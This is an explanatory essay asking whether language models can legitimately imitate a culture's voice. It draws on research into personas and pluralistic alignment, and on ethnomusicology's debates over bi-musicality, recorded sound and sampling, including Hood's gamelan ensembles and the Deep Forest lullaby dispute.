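# Can a language model legitimately speak in a culture's voice it learned only from data?

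## What does it mean for a model to speak in a culture's voice?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn statistical patterns from enormous collections of human writing and use them to produce text and, increasingly, speech. A user can ask for a sermon in the manner of a Baptist preacher, a lament in the style of an Irish ballad or an opinion from a Sudanese refugee, and get a recognisable imitation within seconds. No preacher, singer or refugee set out to teach the model, and nobody from those groups gave it permission. Whether such a performance can be legitimate is a fairly new question for AI researchers. Music scholars have argued over a similar question since the 1950s, because many of them learned to play, record and explain other people's music.

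A culture's voice here means the recognisable manner in which its members speak, sing or write, together with the standpoint that manner suggests. Listeners infer from a turn of phrase where a speaker probably comes from, and they then tend to assume what she has lived through, what she believes and who would vouch for her. A language model can produce the turn of phrase, and most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions listeners attach to it.

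### How a model picks up a manner of speaking

In pre-training, the first of two broad phases in building a model, developers give the program the beginning of a document, have it predict what comes next, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce the error. They repeat this across a vast store of text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why this teaches style along with facts. To predict how a discussion on a web forum will continue, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and ways of writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and style that persists across one speaker's documents, and inferring it makes the rest of that speaker's text easier to predict. Nobody has to label the text by group. If certain spellings, rhythms and proverbs tend to appear together, learning that pattern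 improves the model's predictions. Models of speech and music can learn from recordings in much the same way, using fragments of sound instead of words.

Post-training then narrows the repertoire. Developers reward some replies and discourage others until the model answers, by default, as one helpful character with something like an accent. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models, the programs that score replies during this phase, were biased against African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Even when a user had written in that variety, the reward models favoured replies in mainstream white English.

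A user who wants a different voice from the finished model can write a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a member of a named group or as a given character. The prompt changes only the text from which the model predicts, not the model itself. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes the instruction from the behaviour it produces, since asking for a persona does not guarantee getting it. Persona prompts do have some effect. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), researchers gathered 145,090 posts and comments that models had written under assigned personas, and trained a classifier to identify the persona behind each text. It picked the right one out of 43 in 32.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for random guessing. However, that figure measures how distinct the personas were from one another, so a crude caricature would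 also score well.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, not just its instructions, by training it further on a smaller, chosen body of text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared trained human writers with models that imitated acclaimed authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the models were only prompted, but the preference reversed after fine-tuning. A companion study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), offers a likely reason, which is that fine-tuning removed the clichés and purple prose that prompting had left in and that experts recognise as machine writing. Stylistic fluency, the ability to reproduce surface features convincingly, therefore depends a great deal on method, and a clumsy answer to a prompt is poor evidence that a model could not do better.

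These experiments concern single authors, who have collected works, but a group has no equivalent. What a model learns about a group's speech depends on which texts happened to reach its training data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined openly available training collections and found that African American Language made up as little as 0.007 per cent of documents. Some of this text was hip hop lyrics, which are a real part of Black culture but a poor guide to everyday conversation. Some read to native speakers as if outsiders had written it, and some came from companies' social media accounts. A model that learned a group's voice only from data may therefore have learned it partly from imitations.

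### Four different acts

People use the phrase "speaking in a culture's voice" to mean at least four things, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

A model may use a style without claiming to be someone from the culture it comes from. In *Decoding the Black Box*, Edgar and Hall (2025) gave three chatbots some thirty prompts about the poet Maya Angelou, including requests to adapt her poems for new audiences. ChatGPT rewrote every poem. Claude declined to rewrite "Still I Rise", saying that the poem draws its power from Black experience, but then agreed to write a "companion" poem on similar themes. The resulting poems borrowed Angelou's themes and sometimes a refrain, but they did not purport to be by Angelou or any other Black woman.

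Describing a group is a different task and requires no imitation. Suppose a user asks what *haragei* is, and the model explains in plain English that the Japanese term, literally "belly talk", refers to understanding that people reach without putting it into words. The answer can be right or wrong, like an encyclopedia entry. Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025) discuss this example in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*. They define cultural awareness as the ability to understand the context of a task and how it varies between cultures, and they count a model's agreement with a group's views as part of that ability. Understanding and agreement are better kept separate when considering legitimacy, because one can know a great deal about what a community believes without claiming to believe it.

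A model can also speak as a member of a culture. In late 2025, videos began to appear on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in which an AI-generated Aboriginal man named Jarren, sometimes painted with ochre, introduced Australian animals. Guenzler (2026) reported in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* that a South African man living in New Zealand, Keagan Mason, ran the accounts, that they had close to 200,000 followers, and that many of those followers seemed to take Jarren for a real person. The case involves generated pictures and sound more than text, but a chatbot does the same thing whenever it says "we" of a people. After criticism, the character said in a video that he was not there "to represent any culture or group". Tamika Worrell, an Indigenous studies scholar writing in Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend'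 is actually AI-generated*, asked in reply why the presenter has to look Aboriginal if the videos are only about animals.

Speaking on a group's behalf goes further than speaking as a member of it, because someone treats the model's words as the group's answer. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, describes "Ask Amina", an animated avatar that plays a Sudanese refugee in the Metche camp in Chad. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* reports that the avatar spoke in the first person about fleeing its hometown and trying to keep its children safe, which is speaking as a member. It would speak on the refugees' behalf in its proposed use, where aid workers would ask it survey questions and could take the replies to donors when deciding which population to help first. In a test on 20 questions from surveys of real people, Albrecht counted 16 of Amina's answers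 as correct. Albrecht does not treat that score as sufficient, and recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review and approve any such persona, with real power to change it.

The wording of a sentence does not always show how it is being used. "We need cleaner water" is dialogue in a short story but testimony in a report to a donor. The difference comes from what people do when they request the sentence and pass it on, since the model does the same thing in both cases.

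### Pluralistic alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave according to human intentions and values. The usual method is to collect people's judgements of a model's replies and train the model to give replies that score well overall. This works tolerably when people broadly agree, but when they disagree, it treats their differences as noise around an average. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design systems that serve people with different values and perspectives without averaging them together. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) introduced three terms that the field still uses.

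*Overton pluralism* takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole set instead of picking one. In *steerable pluralism* the user names an attribute, and the model gives an answer that faithfully reflects it. The attribute may be a value or a school of thought, and the paper's own examples include "groups of people from a shared culture". *Distributional pluralism* concerns frequencies. For a question $x$, a model $M$ should be as likely to give any answer $y$ as the members of a chosen population $G$ are:

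$$P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. An Overton answer sets out the defensible positions, such as broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and no change. A steerable model, told to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, argues consistently from that priority. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent among the three positions, a distributional model asked repeatedly should split its answers in the same proportions.

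Of the four acts, Overton pluralism calls mainly for description. The model reports that some people hold one view and others another, and need not pose as any of them. Steerable pluralism calls for speaking as a member whenever the attribute is a group. It also requires more than style. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which applies the idea to organisations' policies, takes "faithfully" to mean that the model really adopts the policy and does not merely mimic its surface outputs. Writing in a group's dialect is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this requirement. Distributional pluralism comes closest to speaking on a group's behalf, because it is typically used to simulate surveys and populations, where the model's answers stand in for those of people whom nobody has asked.

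None of the three forms calls for using a style for its own sake, which may be why poets and musicians find little of their own worry in this literature. Steering is also difficult when the attribute is a population, because its members disagree. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes risk "flattening", or presenting a varied group as if its members all thought alike. Amina, for example, is one invented woman who gives one answer at a time, and a count of correct answers cannot show whether she conveys how much people in the camp disagree. More importantly, all three definitions are standards of accuracy or coverage. A model that perfectly matched a population's opinions would be a very good opinion poll, but that would not make it a delegate. The definitions leave open whether anyone in the group agreed to the arrangement, and who has standing, the entitlement to have one's judgement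 of it count.

The three terms have become common among researchers since 2024. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, described the framework as largely theoretical and set out to supply data. They collected 27,375 ratings of model replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then fine-tuned separate models on the ratings of different groups. The resulting models behaved differently. But raters within each group agreed only modestly about which replies were toxic, with scores between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model trained on "the liberal view" or "the Black view" of toxicity has therefore learned from people who often disagreed about what was toxic. Others have used the definitions as training targets. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language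 Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give Overton-style answers directly.

Researchers mostly approach culture through steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names aligning models with particular cultures as a popular use of steerable pluralism. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods, which are prompting a model to play a person from a given culture and fine-tuning it on cultural data. When Wu and Bodhwani sorted the studies that had both a clear objective and a real human population to compare against, they made 16 assignments to steerable pluralism, 18 to distributional and only 4 to Overton. They found no eligible study that tested whether a model could describe the range of views *within* a country or a subgroup. This gap is odd, because such a description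 would let a model convey a community's disagreements without impersonating anyone.

Wu and Bodhwani also ask whose preferences count as the reference, which the original definitions leave to the user. To show why this matters, they give an example of two groups of equal size. In one group 80 per cent favour an option, and in the other 20 per cent do, so half of the whole population favours it. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the population figure exactly right, even though it is wrong about both groups.

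### The comparison with music

Ethnomusicology is the study of music as something people do together. The British Forum for Ethnomusicology's *About Ethnomusicology* gives the short definition "people making music" and includes Western classical and popular music within the field. Bruno Nettl's textbook *The Study of Ethnomusicology* warns that no simple definition satisfies most of its practitioners. The name dates from the 1950s, when it replaced "comparative musicology". The field's method sets it apart from other music scholarship. Researchers spend long periods with the musicians they study, and usually take lessons and perform.

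That method put scholars in an awkward position, which is why their arguments are useful here. An outsider who has learned to play another people's music well has a skill that Mantle Hood named bi-musicality, but that skill does not necessarily entitle them to record the music, publish it, teach it or explain its meaning in public. Ethnomusicologists have had to work out which of these things skill entitles a person to do, and which depend on something else, such as a teacher's consent or a continuing relationship with the source community, the people from whose practice the music comes. Language models raise the same problem in a purer form, because they can become very fluent without any of the lessons, visits and obligations that normally come with learning somebody else's tradition.

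The comparison has an obvious weakness, because a musician is a person whom a community can correct and hold responsible. A teacher can stop a student mid-phrase and explain that the ornament is wrong, or that this song is not for strangers, and the student can be embarrassed, apologise and behave differently afterwards. If the student ignores all this, the community can blame them and refuse to teach them any more. A model has no such relationship with a community. Developers can retrain it, and the experiment by Ali and colleagues shows that a group's feedback changes what a model produces, so correction is possible in a sense. But a company controls that correction, and the people whose manner the model imitates usually have no say in it.

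The developer, the person who wrote the prompt or the publisher has to be accountable instead. NITV's *No Mob, No Country* (2026) pointed out that Jarren had no Elders, aunties, uncles or cousins, the people who would ordinarily know an Aboriginal man and could tell him that he had gone too far. That left only Mason, whose pages automatically deleted comments that called the videos AI-generated, and who had not answered the *National Indigenous Times* when Guenzler's report appeared.

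## What did ethnomusicologists learn from performing other people's music?

Mantle Hood's 1960 article "The Challenge of Bi-Musicality" argued that anyone who wants to study a foreign musical tradition should first learn to perform it. Hood had already tried this for some years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). His students played the gamelan, an Indonesian orchestra made up mostly of bronze gongs and metal-keyed instruments, with drums guiding the tempo. UCLA's *Ki Mantle Hood (1918-2005) Timeline* (2025) dates the first study group, Udan Mas, to 1954. In 1958 Hood bought a complete Javanese gamelan named Venerable Dark Cloud with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Universities across the United States followed his example, according to UC Davis' *How Javanese Music Enchanted the West*.

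### From transcribing to playing

Hood had studied in Amsterdam from 1951 to 1954 with Jaap Kunst, the leading European authority on Javanese music. Kunst had lived in Java under Dutch rule and exchanged letters for two decades with Mangkunegara VII, a Javanese prince, but he made his name by collecting and describing the music and left the playing to others. Solís (2014) explains in *The Song Is You* that this was normal because scholars of Kunst's generation had trained on written scores and wanted to look objective. Colonial rule also discouraged Europeans from taking lessons, because they stayed in charge when they interviewed a musician but had to follow the musician's instructions when they learned to play.

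Kunst did not oppose Westerners playing gamelan. In 1954 he reported with some pride on Babar Layar, a gamelan group of mostly Dutch young people, and added that listeners in Java appreciated its broadcasts. Bernard Ijzerdraat founded the group. *Gamelans and New Music* names him and Hood among the people who turned the West's gamelans from museum pieces into working instruments.

Cottrell (2007), in *Local Bimusicality Among London's Freelance Musicians*, traces the idea back further, to 1909, when Otto Abraham and Erich von Hornbostel advised researchers without a phonograph to learn to sing the songs themselves, until local people were satisfied. The judges should be people whose compatriots considered them musical, and the researcher should make sure their approval was more than politeness. Abraham and Hornbostel saw learning to sing mainly as a substitute for a phonograph, whereas Hood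 thought it taught things that no machine could.

Hood argued, in part, that students should learn to perform Javanese music before analyzing it, as they do with Western music. Children sing or take piano lessons first, and harmonic analysis makes sense later because they already know how music goes. A gamelan's tunings do not match a piano's, and a listener with Western training tends to hear the difference as a mistake. She has to unlearn that habit before anyone should trust her descriptions.

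Improvisation came last in this process. *From Bi-Musicality to Compositional Poly-Musicality* (Díaz, 2026) quotes Hood calling fluency in it "the crowning achievement" of such study. Hood thought a student could learn the rules of improvisation consciously, but could use them artistically only after absorbing the whole tradition, including its language, religion, customs and history. That involves much more than training the fingers, and few students with a weekly rehearsal can have achieved it. He wanted most students only to understand the music well enough that their analyses would not be embarrassing, and he thought it unlikely that a Westerner would ever compete with local professionals.

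The best evidence that performing teaches something extra comes from teachers' corrections. John Blacking studied the songs of the Venda people of southern Africa in the 1950s. In a passage that Cottrell quotes, Blacking wrote that his teachers insisted on correcting his mistakes, and that he began to learn from this what they expected of a singer and how much deviation they would tolerate. That is hard to work out from recordings alone, because a listener who hears only acceptable performances has to guess roughly where the limits lie, while a singer learns from a correction that she has crossed one.

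The music was also hard to write down. UCLA had solo recordings of some of Java's best players, but the available notation could not capture everything that a master of the rebab, a two-stringed fiddle, did in those recordings. The melograph, a machine that drew melodies as graphs, showed so many tiny changes of pitch that the researchers could no longer find the patterns.

Later scholars questioned Hood's term "bi-musicality" more than his practice. The ethnomusicologist John Baily pointed out that bilingual people have often grown up with both languages, whereas Hood's graduate students in California had not grown up with both musical traditions. Baily also asked how far apart two traditions must be before competence in both counts as bi-musical. Cottrell takes up this question with classically trained freelancers in London, who have to work in several styles to make a living. He calls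 their skill local bimusicality, and mentions similar cases among musicians at Java's radio stations and in the Mexican-American dance bands of 1950s Texas. The skill includes knowing how to dress and behave towards an audience at each kind of job, as well as how to play the music.

These freelancers resemble a language model more than Hood's students do. They produce many styles on request for whoever is paying, and a violinist who can play in five styles is not claiming to come from five places. For them, fluency in someone else's style is an ordinary working skill. But the violinist usually plays with people who know the style and can decline to work with her again.

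### What Hardja Susilo heard in Los Angeles

Hardja Susilo, a dancer and musician from Yogyakarta in central Java, came to UCLA in 1958 to train as an ethnomusicologist and supported himself by teaching gamelan and dance. At his first meeting with the study group, around fifteen Americans played him two pieces from notation copied from a palace manuscript, about the most prestigious written source there was. Susilo was moved that they cared about the music of his culture, but their playing did not sound like the performances he knew. Their improvisations did not use Javanese phrases. Javanese musicians also did not play the pieces as the manuscript had them, so by relying on it the group had gotten the wrong idea of how the pieces were performed.

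Susilo developed his own ear through enculturation, absorbing a culture by growing up in it. From the age of three he lived inside the walled royal quarter of Yogyakarta, across the street from a prince whose musicians played several times a week. Children could not touch the instruments, so for years he only listened. He took up dancing in 1946, after a schoolteacher told the class it would refine their behaviour. He learned to play by imitating the musicians who accompanied the dance practices.

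This complicates Hood's case a little, because Susilo learned a great deal before he played a note. Watching matters to Javanese professionals too. Djoko Walujo, a Javanese teacher whom Hayward (2025) interviewed, recalls assisting an older musician and observing how he played the bonang, a set of small gongs, as a pupil would. Any objection to learning from data therefore has to allow that people learn by listening. But the young Susilo also understood the setting of the music he heard. He knew which dances it went with and who had the good seats, and he spoke a language in which people choose different words for friends, elders and nobles. A recording of the same evening would have included little of this beyond the sound.

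Susilo experienced the same gap as a learner on his way to California. After years of English lessons, he could not understand a waitress in Honolulu who asked how he wanted his eggs.

Growing up in the tradition did not teach Susilo everything, either. He wanted to understand *pathet*, the modal categories by which Javanese musicians judge a piece's mood and its proper place in a performance. Senior players always recognised them but could not explain how, and told him to wait until he was older. He turned to Hood's doctoral thesis, which he later credited with some of the answers. Hood, an outsider, had put into words part of what insiders could only feel, though it still took insiders to judge whether his description was right.

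Susilo taught gamelan in America for more than 45 years, much of that time at the University of Hawai'i, and some of his students became good. In 1973 he took a group to Yogyakarta, where they gave the first public gamelan concert by non-Javanese players at one of the princely houses. But many foreign students lacked time. Javanese institutions do not expect anyone to perform after a single semester, whereas American universities often did, and Susilo admitted putting concerts together after three weeks to attract students. He worried that people would conclude there was not much to learn in Javanese music. A concert could thus misrepresent the Javanese in the plainest sense, by leaving the audience with a false belief about them, even if the students played every note correctly.

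When Solís asked Susilo what right outsiders had to take up gamelan, Susilo said he was honoured, since many Indonesians did not think it worth studying. He did not worry about theft, because nobody lost anything: "if you take it then we have two". This is a good answer to the claim that copying a style takes it away from its owners, but it does not solve the problem of false impressions. Susilo was also speaking only for himself, as a man who had chosen to teach foreigners, and about a court culture that two princes had begun opening to the public in 1918. A singer of secret ritual songs might answer differently.

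### What a student ensemble represents

Susilo gave that answer in *Performing Ethnomusicology* (2004), Solís's edited collection on university world music ensembles. Another contributor, Anne Rasmussen, who plays and teaches Middle Eastern music, held that once you give music away you cannot control what people do with it. Solís cites both to explain why questions of ownership trouble him less than they did when he was a student. Rasmussen is surely right about control, but her remark is about music that somebody knowingly gave, as a teacher does when she accepts a foreign pupil. A family whose wedding songs end up in a company's training data has not given them away in that sense.

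Convenience strongly influences which cultures' music a campus teaches. Most ensembles are large, and a gamelan or mariachi director can always add another player, which helps a music department that depends on enrolments. Scholarly fashion also matters. Javanese gamelans dominated from the 1960s to the 1980s because Hood worked on Java, and showier Balinese ones have multiplied since. Traditions that are small, local or too hard for beginners are mostly left out. Cottrell reports Gage Averill's complaint that the preference for complex ensembles reproduced a Western fetish for sophistication under the pretence of rejecting it.

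A beginner in such a group may barely know the music. J. Lawrence Witzleben, who taught gamelan in Hong Kong, noted that his new students had never heard the music except when they played it themselves. Bruno Nettl once feared that audiences would hear the equivalent of a seventh-grade orchestra representing all of Western music. He later wrote that some of his worries were justified, but that the benefits of learning to perform had vastly outweighed them.

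Several directors have responded by changing what they claim for their groups. Roger Vetter, who started a gamelan at Grinnell College in Iowa, at first wanted his students to understand Javanese music by learning to play it competently. Twenty years later he still tried to reproduce the tradition faithfully, but his stated aims had shifted towards what the students gained, including the experience of achieving something together. Solís goes further and concludes that "the song is us", because the players express themselves at least as much as they express the tradition.

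### Objections and replies

One objection is that these concerts stage a culture for people who do not belong to it. Susilo described the first gamelan concert he saw at UCLA. The tiered instruments were lit in gold, and the students entered in the formal dress of Yogyakarta's palace officials, which Susilo had fitted for them. The audience applauded wildly before anyone had played, and Susilo thought that by then it hardly mattered what the students played. In Java, a host invites guests to an evening of gamelan for free, often to mark a wedding or a circumcision. There is no printed programme, and the musicians are given dinner. Susilo was impressed by the UCLA concert but puzzled that nobody had offered the players even a cup of tea.

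Everything visible on that stage was more or less correct, but the performance gave a poor idea of what such evenings are like at home. This can happen even when the performers are insiders. Debussy famously encountered gamelan at the Paris World's Fair of 1889, but the Javanese musician and scholar Sumarsam points out that the composer heard mostly Sundanese music there, from western Java. When the troupe presented Javanese court dance, the Sundanese musicians accompanied it with whatever they had.

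Solís thinks that the more carefully a director has the group copy costumes, gestures and facial expressions, the more likely someone is to accuse it of naive imitation or neocolonialism. Some colleagues already call the practice "ethnodrag". He recommends admitting openly that the performance is the players' own interpretation. This works well against false beliefs about who the players are, but less well against false beliefs about Java, because an audience can know that it is listening to students from Iowa and still think that gamelan is easy.

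A second complaint is that Western scholars decide what counts as authentic in other people's music. "Authentic" here means correct by the standards of a tradition, whereas the philosopher Joel Rudinow uses "authenticity" for a kind of credibility. Hornbostel and his colleagues wanted to preserve music they considered pure before the West spoiled it. Ricardo Trimillos, who teaches at the University of Hawai'i, observed a milder version of this among foreign teachers of his own day. They make up for lacking a native teacher's cultural credibility by emphasising old repertoire, and can end up preserving styles that musicians in the home country have dropped.

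When Hood did research in Java, he was looking for improvisation, which fascinated him because Western classical music had so little of it. But teachers at the Javanese conservatory he visited admired the notation and unison bowing of Western orchestras, and some required students to play fixed versions of patterns that working musicians varied. Susilo eventually disagreed with both sides. He concluded that Javanese players did vary the patterns on the spot, but within limits set by the instrument, the tempo and the character of the piece, so they had less freedom than Hood may have supposed.

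An insider was therefore in a good position to correct the foreign scholar. But conservatory teachers were insiders too, and anyone who asked "the Javanese" would have got an answer that depended on whom he asked. Javanese composers were also changing the tradition. R.C. Hardjosubroto introduced triple time to gamelan in 1952, and also set the Catholic Mass for it.

Critics also charge that people mistake skill for authority. Susilo noticed this as early as 1957, when he began helping Hood in Java. The conservatory, the palace library and the radio stations admitted Hood, a visiting American professor, and through him Susilo, who had lived in the city nearly all his life without getting in. Scholars who can lead an ensemble also have an advantage in the university job market. In a 2020 open letter to the discipline, the scholar Danielle Brown complained more broadly about who gets to speak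 for whose music.

Hood's defenders can reply that he promised students comprehension, never a licence to speak for Java. Harold Powers, who studied South Indian singing in Madras in the early 1950s, was just as careful. He wrote that his musical "accent" was never quite perfect and that he lacked an Indian singer's years of practice. Even so, he gave a full concert there of about three hours. A Madras audience could judge how good he was, but an audience in Los Angeles usually could not, so skill was most easily mistaken for authority there. Chatbots have the same problem on a much larger scale, because the people who ask them to explain or imitate a culture are often the least able to check the result.

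### Five conditions, applied to a model

Accounts of outsiders' performances repeatedly mention long apprenticeship, correction, acknowledgement, invitation and continuing obligation, though no one in this literature drew up a list of what makes such a performance acceptable. The accounts come mainly from people who taught or studied successfully, so teachers who refused are largely missing.

Long apprenticeship gave students skill, much of which a model can get from data. When the question was how far a Westerner could go, Hood's answer was "How much time does he have?" Time is hardly a constraint for a model, so its fluency doesn't show that anyone made an effort or a sacrifice to learn. Apprenticeship also taught students when not to play. Díaz spent time in Brazil with musicians of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion whose followers believe certain drum patterns summon deities who possess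 the dancers. They want those patterns played only in houses of worship, where people can look after a possessed dancer. For a concert piece that drew on the religion's music, Díaz altered the rhythms, used unconsecrated drums and avoided full sentences from the sacred songs. A model might learn the same rule from an article like his, but from recordings alone it would learn only the rhythms.

Correction has the clearest equivalent in language models, since developers can retrain a model on ratings from the group it imitates. Users can also object in conversation, and the model will usually adjust, though it may not retain the correction afterward. Ratings are less informative than Blacking's lessons, because a low score does not explain what was wrong. Abraham and Hornbostel's old advice also applies fairly well to ratings. A developer would need raters whom the source community considers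 good judges, and some way to tell approval from politeness.

Even then, somebody has to act on what the raters say. While composing his piece, Díaz built a passage from three well-known songs of capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, and sent it to practitioners. None of them recognised the songs, but he left the passage as it was. He could at least explain that decision to them face to face.

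Even ethnomusicologists were slow to acknowledge their teachers in print. In 1958 William Malm described Japanese drum strokes in such detail that he had almost certainly played them, but his article never mentions a lesson. Solís treats Paul Berliner's *The Soul of Mbira*, a later study of Zimbabwean music, as a landmark because Berliner wrote openly about his teachers. A language model can acknowledge its sources only partially at best. It can state that it is a machine, and its developer can publish a list of the collections it was trained on. But it usually cannot name the singer or grandmother a particular phrase came from, because training blends her words with those of thousands of others.

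A general-purpose model has no equivalent of an invitation if its developer gathered its training text without asking. Hood, by contrast, wrote to the head of palace ceremonies in Tokyo around 1960 to request a teacher of *gagaku*, the court music of Japan, as he recalled in a 1972 interview that UCLA (2024) has published. After some days of consultation, the palace sent Suenobu Togi, whose family had served the emperors since the eighth century. By Hood's account, Togi earned about 82 dollars a month at the palace and had been playing the cello in a nightclub jazz band to get by, which would make him an example of local bimusicality.

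The request also created obligations. Hood had agreed that Togi would go home after two years, and when Togi asked for a third, Hood felt bound to write to Tokyo. The palace demanded Togi back and offered a replacement. Togi stayed for the third year anyway, then returned to Japan, and Hood spent three years helping him obtain an immigrant's visa. Hood could not satisfy both the palace and Togi, and he had to keep dealing with both. Other ethnomusicologists describe longer obligations, such as being expected to promote a teacher's reputation or career for years after the lessons end. With a language model, any such obligation would fall to the company behind it. A company that never approached anyone in the palace's position has no agreement to keep and no one to contact when its plans change.

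## What happened when recordings carried voices to strangers?

Hardja Susilo could correct his students when they got a phrase wrong. Most people who have borrowed music from far away had only records and no such teacher, so records are a closer match for training data than gamelan lessons are. Ethnomusicologists have traced a few of these records in detail, from the original singer to the people who eventually collected the royalties.

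The Canadian composer R. Murray Schafer coined the word "schizophonia" for the splitting of a sound from its source by recording it and playing it back elsewhere. In *Pygmy POP* (1996), Steven Feld combined the idea with "mimesis", the Greek word for imitation, to describe how people copy and reuse sounds that recording has separated from their makers. They may sample part of the recording digitally for a new one, or play the music again by ear. Feld argues that this kind of exchange creates powerful bonds between people and equally powerful divisions, and he does not use "schizophonic mimesis" as a synonym for theft. Feld has taken part himself, by publishing rainforest recordings.

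### A whistle, a beer bottle and a pop song

In 1966 Simha Arom and Geneviève Taurelle issued an LP of music by the Ba-Benzélé, a forest people of the Central African Republic. (Outsiders have long called the Ba-Benzélé and other forest peoples "pygmies", a word many now find demeaning.) On the opening track a young woman performs *hindewhu*. Her one-note whistle is seven or eight centimetres long and cut from a pawpaw twig. She alternates between blowing it and singing or yodelling a note or two, making a continuous melody that keeps leaping back to the whistle's pitch. The word *hindewhu* imitates this sound rather than naming the whistle. Hunters returning to camp play it to announce a successful hunt, and the women whistle and sing in reply. Arom and Taurelle explained all this carefully in their notes to the track, but they identified the player only as a young Benzélé woman.

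Seven years later the jazz pianist Herbie Hancock remade his best-known tune, "Watermelon Man", for *Headhunters*, the first jazz album to go gold. His percussionist Bill Summers opened the new version by blowing across a beer bottle. Feld compared the two recordings and concluded that Summers had copied the young woman's solo. Summers kept the alternation and the intervals but smoothed out the tone and fitted everything to a strict beat. The sleeve listed him as playing "hindewho", as though it were an instrument, and credited Hancock as the piece's author.

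In 1985 Feld telephoned Hancock and asked whether the copy gave him any legal or moral concern. Hancock was friendly and answered readily that it was "a brothers kind of thing", something for brothers to work out among themselves. He said he could go over there and talk to them but didn't need to, because he knew it was OK. Feld then asked whether musicians could pay their sources without going through the industry. Hancock replied that his people had had more stolen from them than anyone and knew what it was like to hear their own tune become somebody else's hit. He said this was different because "we're all making African music".

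Feld declines to call Hancock's claim naive or self-serving. He notes that Hancock could have pointed out that copyright law allowed musicians to "adapt" traditional songs, or that hundreds of performers were doing it. Hancock instead made a moral claim, that recycling an oral tradition is part of how African American musicians work. Their long history of quoting one another, most famously in hip-hop, gives him some support.

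The claim still has weaknesses. It calls two parties brothers, though one of them was a woman who was not consulted. It also blurs many of the differences between African peoples. On the album cover, Hancock's head becomes a mask of the Baule, who live in Ivory Coast, and Summers holds rattles of the Yoruba, who live mainly in Nigeria, while the sound at the start of the track came from a forest far from both. Feld's own reservation is about the record company, Columbia, which later became part of Sony. Its business was owning music, and it never answered his repeated enquiries about the *hindewhu*.

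In 1994 Madonna looped a short sample of that opening beneath her song "Sanctuary", on the album *Bedtime Stories*. This time the paperwork was thorough. Her label, Warner Brothers, licensed and paid for the sample, named *Headhunters* and its owner in the notes, gave Hancock a co-writing credit and answered Feld's enquiry almost at once. The critic Jon Pareles, reviewing the album, heard "pygmylike hoots", yet none of the five credited songwriters is Ba-Benzélé. The documents were complete for what Warner had licensed, which was a recording of an American blowing on a bottle.

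By then the sound had also lost its original purpose. Feld begins his history with the Mbuti, another forest people. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull found that they sang to wake and please the forest, especially when hunting was poor or someone had died. Nobody could guess from "Sanctuary" that a few notes might once have served a purpose like that, or even that they had announced dinner.

### A lullaby from Malaita

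*A Sweet Lullaby for World Music* (Feld, 2000) follows a recording of "Rorogwela," an unaccompanied lullaby. Afunakwa, a Baegu woman from northern Malaita in the Solomon Islands, sang it in 1969 or 1970 for Hugo Zemp, an ethnomusicologist at the Musée de l'Homme in Paris. UNESCO released the recording on LP in 1973 and on CD in 1990. Specialists in Pacific music knew it well, but hardly anyone else bought it.

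In 1992, Eric Mouquet and Michel Sanchez sampled the recording of Afunakwa for an album called *Deep Forest*, also the name of their group. They set her voice to a drum machine, added yodels and water-splashing games from Central Africa, and called the result "Sweet Lullaby". She sings the first chorus alone. In the second, digital copies of her voice and a studio chorus surround her, and by the third her voice is lost among the others. The album opens with a deep voice telling listeners, in English, about "little men and women" who live somewhere in the jungle: "They are your past. Maybe they are your future." It sold about four million copies, and companies including Coca-Cola and Porsche licensed songs from it for commercials.

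Accounts differ on whether Deep Forest had permission. Noriko Aikawa, an official at UNESCO, approached Zemp in 1992 about a different recording, which he had made in West Africa. She told him the project was in honour of Earth Day. Zemp listened to an extract over the telephone and refused. Some time later Francis Bebey, a well-known African composer, called at the request of the group's production company, Celine Music, and urged him to reconsider. Zemp respected Bebey and thought the record would help to protect rainforests, so he agreed. Bebey wrote to Celine Music that it could use forty seconds of Zemp's disc.

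When Zemp eventually heard the album, he found Afunakwa, about whom nobody had asked him, and nothing from his West African disc for UNESCO. He later heard her in a shampoo commercial on French television. He went to see Aikawa and read the file. Celine Music had written to Auvidis, the company that licensed UNESCO's recordings, to confirm that Zemp had changed his mind. Auvidis had passed the question to Aikawa, who never answered, so Auvidis never replied to Celine Music. Deep Forest insisted in 1996 that it had full authorisation from Auvidis, but the director of Auvidis wrote that he had authorised nothing. Zemp wanted to say in print that one of them was lying, but the editor of the *Yearbook for Traditional Music* cut the sentence because the journal could not afford a lawsuit. The dispute was still unresolved when Feld published his account in 2000.

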